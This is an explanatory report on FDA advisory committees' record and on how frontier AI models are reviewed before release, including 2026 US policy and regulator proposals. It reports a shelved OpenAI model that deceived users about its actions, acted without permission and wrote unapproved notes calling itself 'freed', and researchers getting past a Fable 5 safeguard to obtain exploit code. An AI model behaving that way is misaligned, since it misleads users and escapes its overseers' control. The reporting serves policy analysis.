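Several supporters on the panel gave reasons that had little to do with the trial evidence. They spoke of "medical freedom", according to Gulf News' *US panel backs trendy peptides despite safety concerns*. David Pope, the pharmacy executive, said he wanted to return the decision to patients, doctors and pharmacists, according to Boston 25 News' *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr*. Members who think patients should decide for themselves can vote yes on very weak evidence. Academics on the panel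 mostly voted no. One of them, the liver specialist Brian Lee, said the measured effect of BPC-157 was smaller than a typical placebo response.

Lurie, who wrote the 2006 study and now runs a consumer group, said the administration had "stacked the committee". Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called it highly unusual for a committee to vote against FDA staff's advice, but the panel on the melanoma treatment RP1 did so the same month, so such a vote is weak evidence of stacking. Stronger evidence is that Kennedy's office nominated sellers of the products shortly before a vote on them, and the sellers' votes decided the outcome on BPC-157.

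The committee narrowly rejected emideltide, so the new members did not give Kennedy every result he might have wanted. Even so, the FDA can learn less from the peptide votes than it could have from votes by members chosen without regard to their views. Conflict-of-interest rules can only partly prevent this problem. A stricter screen might have excluded the six sellers, but Kennedy's office could then have nominated people who shared their opinion and had nothing to sell.

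## Whether committee review predicts fewer safety problems after approval

Better members, questions and voting rules matter only if they lead to better decisions. Safety records after approval offer one check on this, and researchers could use them to answer three different questions:

- Do drugs that went to a committee have fewer safety problems than drugs that did not?
- Do drugs approved after a favourable vote have fewer problems than drugs approved against the vote?
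- Does a better procedure, such as simultaneous voting, lead to fewer problems?

Only the question about procedure seems to have a direct published answer, and that answer depends on a few dozen safety problems.

### Why reviewed drugs can look more dangerous

The FDA tends to send committees the applications it finds difficult. Suppose it approves 400 drugs, half of them hard to judge and half easy. Without a committee, 30% of the hard drugs and 6% of the easy ones would later have a serious safety problem. Suppose also that committee review prevents a third of these problems, which lowers the rates to 20% and 4%, and that the FDA sends 150 of the hard drugs and 50 of the easy ones to committees.

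| | Hard drugs with a problem | Easy drugs with a problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a committee | 30 of 150 | 2 of 50 | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Not sent | 15 of 50 | 9 of 150 | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The committees prevented 16 of the 48 problems the reviewed drugs would otherwise have had, but these drugs still have a third more problems than the others. Comparing only drugs whose applications were hard to judge would reveal the benefit, but outsiders rarely know which applications the FDA's staff found hard.

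Published figures show higher rates of market withdrawal and boxed warnings among new drugs that committees recommended than among new drugs generally. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covers 219 new drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. Companies withdrew 11 of them (5%) for safety reasons, and 30 (14%) received a boxed warning after approval. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the study of the 2007 voting change, includes 70 new drugs that committees recommended between 1999 and mid-2007 and the FDA then approved. Six of these (9%) left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, and 20 (29%) received a new or stronger boxed warning.

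The comparison is crude because the studies define problems differently and follow drugs for different periods, and many of the 70 drugs are probably also among the 219. The gap could have arisen whether committees prevented many problems or none.

### Studies of safety after approval

The best-known study of safety problems after approval, by Downing and colleagues (2017), did not test whether committee review made a difference. Committee review is not among the characteristics the study examined, as listed in Patient Care Online's *Drug Safety, Post-FDA Approval*, which include the drug's class, its type of approval and the length of the FDA's review. The study covered 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract reproduced in katheride's *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog post, 71 of the drugs had a total of 123 "safety events": 3 withdrawals, 61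 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which are public notices about a new risk. Events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for the comparison group, and 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval as for other drugs.

Findings about what predicts safety problems after approval can be fragile. One study found that drugs approved close to the FDA's target dates for decisions had 1.9 times as many safety events as others, but Schick and colleagues found no such link. In the FDA's own count of 314 drugs, 5 of the 88 approved near the deadline were withdrawn (5.7%), compared with 6 of the other 226 (2.7%), a gap that could easily arise by chance. Any effect of committees on withdrawals would be just as hard to detect in samples like these.

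Schick and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen most of these problems from the data they had. Neither the size of a drug's trials nor the timing of its approval predicted a later withdrawal or boxed warning. If that is right, a committee reading the same data has little chance of preventing such problems. However, they tested only information that was easy to quantify. Their model probably missed things a specialist might notice, such as a trial's exclusion of the patients most likely to be harmed.

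Some evidence from inside the FDA suggests that arguing before approval helps. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) examined 174 drugs approved between 2011 and 2015. For 42 of them, the agency's reviewers had disagreed about something important, such as the drug's safety or which patients should get it. The FDA later took a safety action on 38% of those 42 drugs, compared with 62% of the rest. The disputed drugs also carried a boxed warning at approval more often, so the disagreements may have led the FDA to warn doctors earlier.

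That explanation is plausible, but an early boxed warning does not usually remove the need for a later one. In Schick and colleagues' data, drugs approved with a boxed warning were 3.9 times as likely as other drugs to receive one later, generally for an unrelated risk. The disagreements were also between employees who had worked on an application for months. A committee that meets for a day might not have the same effect.

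### Too few drugs approved against the vote

Researchers need enough drugs approved both with and against their committees' advice to compare the two groups. Daval and colleagues examined votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved 142 new drugs after a favourable vote but only 20 against the committee's latest vote.

If the usual withdrawal rate is 5%, the FDA could expect one withdrawal among the 20 drugs approved against the committee's vote. Even if approving a drug against the vote doubled the risk to 10%, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none. Boxed warnings are more common, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30%, researchers would still need about 60 drugs approved against the vote and seven times as many approved with it. At the pace of 2010–2021, it would take more than 30 years to reach those numbers.

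The two groups also differ in ways that have little to do with the quality of the vote. Companies often submitted new data after a negative vote, so the FDA may have approved a better-tested drug than the one the committee saw. Many negative votes were about whether a drug worked, which can't be judged from a list of injuries. Zohydro and aducanumab, two of the most disputed approvals, both left the market, but neither counts as a safety withdrawal.

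Two of the six drugs that committees first opposed and later supported had very different outcomes. The FDA asked the maker of lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, to withdraw it in 2020 because of a possible cancer risk. The other drug, dapagliflozin, became a standard treatment for diabetes and heart failure. People could therefore use these cases to either defend or criticize the committees' initial caution.

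### Safety records before and after the voting change

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* has the only published figures linking a committee procedure to later safety problems. The researchers looked up what happened to the new drugs in their sample that committees had recommended and the FDA had approved.

| | Sequential voting (before August 2007) | Simultaneous voting (from August 2007) |
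|---|---|---|
| New drugs evaluated | 116 | 215 |
| Recommended by the committee | 78 (67%) | 155 (72%) |
| Recommended and then approved by the FDA | 70 | 145 |
| Withdrawn or discontinued for safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning on a drug approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning on a drug approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

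The rates of withdrawals, new boxed warnings and stronger warnings all fell, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly among them. If the risk of withdrawal had not changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 10% of the time. For new boxed warnings, the figure is about 0.2%. The fall in stronger warnings was small and could easily be due to chance.

These raw rates favour the later drugs because they have had less time to develop problems. According to an earlier study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, only half of new boxed warnings appear within seven years of a drug's launch. If every drug in both groups had a 2% chance of a new boxed warning each year, 30% of the earlier drugs would have one after 18 years on the market, compared with 18% of the later drugs after 10 years.

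The researchers therefore also used a Cox model, which compares drugs at the same age. It estimates a hazard ratio, which is the rate of problems in one group divided by the rate in the other. A value below 1 means that the later drugs had fewer problems. The estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, were:

- 0.063 for a new boxed warning, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.45
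- 0.25 for withdrawal, from about 0.01 to 7.5
- 4.7 for a stronger boxed warning, from about 0.1 to 250

Only the result for new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals suggests fewer of them after committee review, but it is also compatible with a large increase. The estimate for stronger warnings suggests an increase.

The significant result is also suspiciously large. The raw rate of new boxed warnings fell by 73%. Part of that fall came from the shorter history of the later drugs, so comparing drugs at the same age should make it smaller, but the model estimates a fall of 94%. The model adjusts for more than a dozen characteristics of the meetings and compares drugs only within the same committee, yet the data include just 20 new boxed warnings. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each variable, and models with far fewer often produce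 extreme estimates. The estimate may well be right about the direction of the change, but its size is unreliable.

### What else changed in 2007

The share of approved drugs in the study that had a boxed warning from the start also rose, from 39% under sequential voting to 53% under simultaneous voting. The comparison of new warnings leaves these drugs out. If the FDA had become quicker to put warnings on risky drugs, the drugs left in the comparison would be safer as a group, whatever the committees did.

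The researchers' explanation is that committees had become better at identifying risks before approval. Counting new and stronger warnings together avoids part of the problem, because it includes every approved drug. The share of drugs with either kind of warning fell from 20 of 70 (29%) to 20 of 145 (14%), but the later drugs had spent less time on the market.

Congress also expanded the FDA's safety powers in 2007, in the same law that limited conflict-of-interest waivers. The agency could now require more studies after approval and gained better means of monitoring drugs in use. The effect on a comparison like this could go either way, because a study counts only the problems that someone finds:

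recorded problems = actual problems × share found and acted on

Closer monitoring finds a larger share of safety problems, which would make drugs approved later look worse. But if the FDA addresses a risk early with a study or a restriction, a boxed warning or withdrawal may become unnecessary.

In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* found that the share of drugs eventually withdrawn did not change between 1990 and 2009. But reports of side effects rose by about 800% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Monitoring might have improved while review before approval became less strict, with the two effects cancelling out. The study could not rule this out without the regulator's internal documents.

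*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared safety actions on all new US drugs approved before and after the 2007 law took effect, whether or not a committee had reviewed them. It counted actions within five years of approval, so older drugs had no extra time to develop problems. The FDA took a safety action on 34 of 164 drugs (21%) approved before the law took effect and 57 of 396 (14%) approved afterwards, a relative fall of 31% (95% confidence interval from a 53% fall to a 2% rise). After adjustment for the kinds of drugs approved, there was no statistically significant difference in the time to the first action.

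So safety actions may have been falling for new drugs in general when the committees changed their voting procedure. A fall of 31% could explain much, but not all, of the halving of boxed warnings among committee drugs, and the later drugs' shorter history could explain some of the rest. Simultaneous voting may have made committees' recommendations safer, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

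Drugs that never went to a committee could have served as a comparison group, since the voting change did not affect them. The *Management Science* researchers said they could not identify a comparable group, and it is an obstacle that the two kinds of drugs differ in how hard they are to evaluate. But that difference matters less when comparing trends than when comparing levels. If boxed warnings fell much more among drugs that committees reviewed than among the others, it would be harder to attribute the decline to the 2007 law.

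### What a boxed warning can reveal about a mistake

A later boxed warning often has little to do with the quality of the committee's advice. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial programme with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of producing no cases (0.9999^3000). Doctors will find the problem if millions of people then take the drug. Consistent with this, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. Approving a popular drug can therefore look like a worse decision than approving an equally dangerous one that few people take.

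Many warnings also concern risks that the FDA already knew about in a milder form. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that most later boxed warnings on antibody drugs followed an ordinary warning about the same risk, typically by 3.6 years. The FDA accepts more risk when a disease is serious. Schick and colleagues found that drugs with priority review, a faster process for important treatments, were 3.5 times as likely to receive a later boxed warning. *FDA Officials* quotes their explanation that "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable" for such drugs.

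A warning can be mistaken. In 2009 the FDA required one for Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, because of reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric problems. In October 2014 the agency consulted a committee about removing it. Racoosin (2025) notes that there was no precedent for how strong the evidence had to be, and 11 of the 17 members voted to delay a decision. The FDA removed the warning in 2016, after a large trial found less risk than the agency had feared. A researcher who collected data in 2015 would have recorded Chantix as a safety problem, but one who collected data in 2017 might not have.

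Withdrawals are a clearer sign that something went wrong, but they are rare. Begosh and colleagues add that withdrawals can depend on factors other than a drug's safety. A company may be more willing to withdraw a drug that sells badly than a profitable one.

### Good drugs that never reached patients

These figures cannot show how often good drugs were wrongly rejected. If a committee opposes a good drug and the FDA refuses it, researchers have no American patients to follow. The *Management Science* study therefore has no safety record for most of the drugs that committees did not recommend (38 before the change and 60 after it).

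A committee could reduce its errors of commission by rejecting more drugs. The researchers found that committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs under simultaneous voting, which suggests that this was not why errors fell. But it does not show that committees rejected fewer good drugs.

The share of drugs a committee recommends and the number of bad ones among them aren't enough to tell whether it is turning down more good drugs than before. Suppose a committee reviews 100 drugs, 70 of them good, and recommends 60 good ones and 10 bad ones. It has turned down 10 good drugs. A later committee also reviews 100 drugs and recommends 70, but only 5 of those are bad, so 65 are good. If 70 of the drugs it reviewed were good, as before, it turned down only 5 good ones and made fewer errors of both kinds. If 80 were good, it turned down 15.

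Researchers could recover part of the missing record by following drugs that the FDA refused but Europe or Canada approved, and drugs such as dapagliflozin that the FDA refused at first but approved later. Both groups would overrepresent good drugs, because companies rarely persist with a product they think will fail.

### What a convincing test would need

The FDA could test whether committee review predicts fewer safety problems by choosing at random which applications go to a committee. The lottery would cover applications where officials see a reasonable case for a meeting but not an urgent need, and the two groups would be equally difficult on average. Researchers would follow every drug for the same length of time, including those the FDA refused, and count patients helped as well as patients harmed. Independent experts who did not know which drugs had gone to a committee would judge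 whether each problem had been foreseeable from the original application.

It would be difficult to find enough drugs to randomly assign to committee review or no review. Suppose committee review halved the share of drugs with a safety action within five years, from 14% to 7%. Researchers would need about 290 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect that large. The FDA approved only 560 new drugs in the 19 years that Doernberg and colleagues studied, and most would be unsuitable for random assignment.

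A cheaper test would look only at the decisions that a committee changed. Before each meeting, the FDA's reviewers would record whether they intended to approve the drug, for which patients and with what warnings. Any later departure from that plan would be a possible effect of the meeting, and later trials could show whether it was an improvement. The melanoma treatment RP1, which the FDA approved over its reviewers' objections after a favourable vote, is close to such a case. Its confirmatory trial should help show whether patients benefited from the approval.

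## How frontier AI models are reviewed before release

A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. No such rule covers frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level of their time. As of December 2026, the developer decides when to release a model. Outsiders test some models before release, mostly because the developer has agreed to it. The federal government has also used export controls to force two released models offline.

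### Who decides inside the companies

Developers run their own safety tests and judge the results against their own standards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advised the company's leadership, and the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. Anthropic's policy at that time left the decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer. OpenAI's safety group therefore had about as much formal power as an FDA advisory committee, but it did not meet in public.

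Companies sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that the model deceived users, misrepresenting its own actions more often than earlier products did, and sometimes acted without their permission, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. During training it occasionally added unapproved instructions to notes summarising its work. In one note it wrote that it was "freed" and should "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI said this behaviour was extremely rare.

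OpenAI's decision shows that a company may withhold a release because of its own tests, even when it is racing rivals. But OpenAI could have released the model anyway, and still can, without anyone else's consent. Drug companies also abandon drugs after bad trials, but if one wants to go ahead despite the results, the FDA can refuse approval.

Anthropic has also slowed down by postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January and waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to an Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Employees who object to an AI release have no public hearing comparable to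 the advisory committee meeting where the FDA's statistical reviewer argued against aducanumab.

### What outside testers see

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. Outside evaluators usually get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They can therefore examine only what the company lets them see, and may not be free to publish what they find.

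Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that officials fired a new CAISI director within days of hiring him. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask about the centre's capacity and independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

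A newer idea is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They could then notice a problem months before release, whereas an FDA committee usually sees a drug at the end of development. But the evaluators' job is to check safeguards, and the power to block a model would belong to the government under a law that Congress has not passed.

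### Thirty days of government access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after the alarm over Mythos. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

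The 30 days come before the first release to these partners, which may be well before the public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

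The order calls this framework voluntary and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have authorised such licensing without authority from Congress. Formally, then, the government can examine a model but cannot block its release.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and it was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Large companies had seen it by September, but the administration had largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria. De Mooy adds that developers had no published way to challenge a decision.

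Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. De Mooy accepts this but points out that export-control rules have long published their thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check on errors (Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). The federation proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they do not rely on developers' money.

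### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Ten days after the executive order, the government stopped two models through a licence requirement instead. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", including its own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, 18 days after the letter (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

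The dispute began when security researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them, according to TechCentral. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same and that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

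Without a published technical assessment, it is hard to tell whether the danger justified the shutdown. When the FDA refuses an application, it at least tells the company in a letter what is wrong with it. The company that reported the flaw and the company that disputed it both had commercial interests. The government had already been fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and some critics suspected retaliation.

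The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on a 2018 export law, but the software never leaves the country when someone abroad uses a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

The shutdown made the framework look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this amounts to licensing, and Ball had reached the same conclusion in June. Ball also predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. He was proved wrong within weeks, because the administration cleared GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished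 in August. But his complaint that nobody knew the requirements was still valid.

### The accord, state laws and the European Union

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House to police themselves. They met officials again on 3 December and set dates for some of the work. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and an independent committee of its board "will aim to" review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House statement does not mention any power to stop a release.

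Several states have gone further and passed binding laws. Tam, in *United States*, summarises them:

- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.
- Connecticut's narrower law covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

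California lets companies design their own safeguards but gives government bodies ways to check their claims. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that this approach has inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. The approach should produce evidence that regulators now lack, but an auditor can find that a company followed its framework perfectly even if the framework was too weak.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test the models, including with simulated attacks, to reduce the risks and to report serious incidents, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and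 fine companies that do not comply. The Commission therefore has a clearer legal basis for acting against a model than Lutnick had in June.

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Commission if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel resembles an FDA advisory committee in that its members are outsiders and the Commission makes the decision. But developers do not need approval to release a model in Europe, so the panel does not vote on applications.

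### Proposals for a regulator that could refuse

The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who would make the decision and when a refusal would become binding.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Would a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (July) | An industry-funded standards body backed by the government | Not at first, but later for the US market |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (June and November) | A federal agency, with independent evaluators | Yes |
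| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist (October) | A regulator modelled on the FDA | Yes |
| Martijn Rasser, security analyst (July) | A new federal review agency | Yes, for a limited time and subject to court review |
| Bills in Congress | Differs from bill to bill | Under some of them, but none has become law |

Hassabis based his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Independent technical experts would hold most seats on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft,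 OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, and by mid-July the White House was reviewing a version of it.

The plan's weak points are its funding and the fact that compliance is voluntary at first. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the plan to credit-rating agencies, which took money from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The FDA also collects fees from the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot skip its review. TechCentral reported that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

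Amodei instead wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Anthropic's June framework would make each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. According to The Decoder, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from picking the most lenient one. In November, Amodei added to his proposal a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop its successor. The wait would address a risk that a review before public release could miss, because a company can already be using a model internally by then.

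David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Anthropic had gone public two weeks before the November essay, so its interests deserve scrutiny. But the plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models. An exemption for small developers, as Hassabis proposes, would address much of Sacks's objection, though it could also exempt small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

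Hinton, a Nobel laureate, would make companies convince a regulator that a model is safe. He noted that drug companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to persuade the FDA. In November he called for an international authority to which companies would submit evidence on benefits and harms. His proposal would shift the burden of proof more than any other in the table, but he has not said what evidence would be enough.

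Rasser would put that burden on the government. The agency he proposes would have 30 days to review a model before release. In an emergency, it could complete a first review in 72 hours and then impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless it produced independently validated findings in time. De Mooy similarly wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a legal power to restrict it. American drug law had a similar default when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide.

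The bills in Congress range from reporting rules to a ban. According to Tam, several bipartisan proposals would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, or provide ways to shut down a dangerous system. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting one of them, the FRONTIER Act, and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which makes a law more likely, but Trump can veto it.

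No company or government appears to have outside experts vote on whether to release an AI model, and none of the proposals in the table is known to include one. Hassabis's proposed board would come closest because most of its members would be independent. But he describes tests that a model must pass, whereas an FDA committee judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. If the tests were good enough, experts might have little left to vote on after seeing the results. They would still have to decide beforehand which capabilities to test and how much risk a model could carry and still pass.

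## Which lessons carry over to the release of AI models

The idea of an FDA for AI predates the proposals of 2026. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes earlier supporters, including Andrew Tutt, who compared complex drugs with black-box algorithms, and Sam Altman, who asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Most of the debate is about whether a regulator should be able to refuse a release, and much less is about how outside experts should advise that regulator, although the FDA's record is more useful on the second question.

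### The argument over an FDA for AI

*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, makes the fullest case for borrowing from the FDA. Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. They find that the models are at least as complex as these devices and more novel, and recommend that developers prove a model's safety to a regulator before release. Because nobody yet knows which tests are informative, the regulator would start with light requirements and tighten them as it learned. The paper wrongly describes advisory committees as sometimes deciding on approval, when they only advise the FDA.

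*Certified Safe* (2024) prefers the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* considers approval practical because so few companies can afford to train such models.

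The AI Now Institute calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor". Many of the people it consulted did not want to copy the agency, but the institute admires how the FDA made companies produce knowledge. Drug makers learned much more about how their products worked once they needed evidence to sell them. An AI regulator could similarly demand evidence of benefits, which AI policy has neglected in favour of risks.

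In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that a simple version of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, many different parties shape it, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. They hoped that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation would remove some of these obstacles.

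Opponents reject FDA-style approval for AI altogether. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who had said the administration might allow advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe". The essay argues that the FDA's caution has killed people by delaying good drugs, and that the same caution about AI would hold back the whole economy.

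### A product that changes and has many uses

A drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, but a developer can update an AI model or connect it to new tools at any time. The FDA already has this problem with medical software. In August 2025 it finalised guidance that lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes to an algorithm, according to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*. Manufacturers must describe the changes, explain how they will make them and assess the impact. An AI regulator could take the same approach and require a new review for any change outside the plan.

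The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the danger of "predicate creep", in which the FDA clears each new device because it resembles an earlier one, until the latest is far removed from the use the agency first approved. An AI regulator could limit similar drift by comparing each update with the last version it fully reviewed.

The FDA precedent is weaker for AI models because they lack a defined use. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms for one group of patients, whereas the same AI model may write school essays and search software for flaws. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical summit report which warned that AI tools with many tasks "seriously challenge" the FDA's practice of reviewing a device for its intended use.

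The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review works best on finished applications, such as a hiring tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a review of the underlying model and a second review for high-risk uses. Which approach is better depends on the harm. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, but a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in any application that gives people access to that ability. A panel could therefore assess a model for a few dangerous capabilities before release, but it could not credibly weigh all the benefits and harms of a general-purpose model.

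### Tests, data and time

The analogy between drugs and AI models is weakest in what tests can predict. If 3,000 typical patients take a drug and none has a certain injury, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate a group this size would have no cases only about 5% of the time. Three thousand failed attempts to misuse a model don't support a similar conclusion, because attackers choose their own requests, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is no settled science of assessing frontier models.

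A hacking test resembles a surrogate endpoint because it stands in for the damage criminals would do with the model. The FDA never asked the aducanumab panel whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients. An AI regulator should ask its panel directly whether a model that succeeds in a test is likely to lead to harm outside the test.

Drug companies must also supply the evidence, and gaps in it count against them, whereas AI developers mostly choose what to share. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments. Congress could require disclosure by law, though AI Now Institute expects court challenges. Companies could claim that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech. Congress would also have to spell out the regulator's powers, because since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous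 statute. Until it does, nobody would have the FDA's power to act on a panel's vote about a model.

There is also less time to review an AI model. FDA reviewers have six to ten months, after trials that often take years, while the American framework for AI gives the government up to 30 days. A regulator could gain time by starting its review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. But a regulator that delayed a release would probably learn less than the FDA did by delaying thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe. Nobody outside the developer is using an unreleased model, so new evidence would have to come from further tests or a limited release.

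### Experts, bystanders and recall

The FDA sometimes struggles to find specialists without ties to drug companies, and an AI regulator would find it harder. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Even METR, a nonprofit that tests models independently, receives computing credits from AI companies.

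This shortage weakens the case for a panel made up only of AI researchers. But a panel on hacking would also need people who defend networks, and one on biological weapons would need biologists, many of whom have no ties to AI companies. Government money for salaries and computing power would further enlarge the pool of independent experts.

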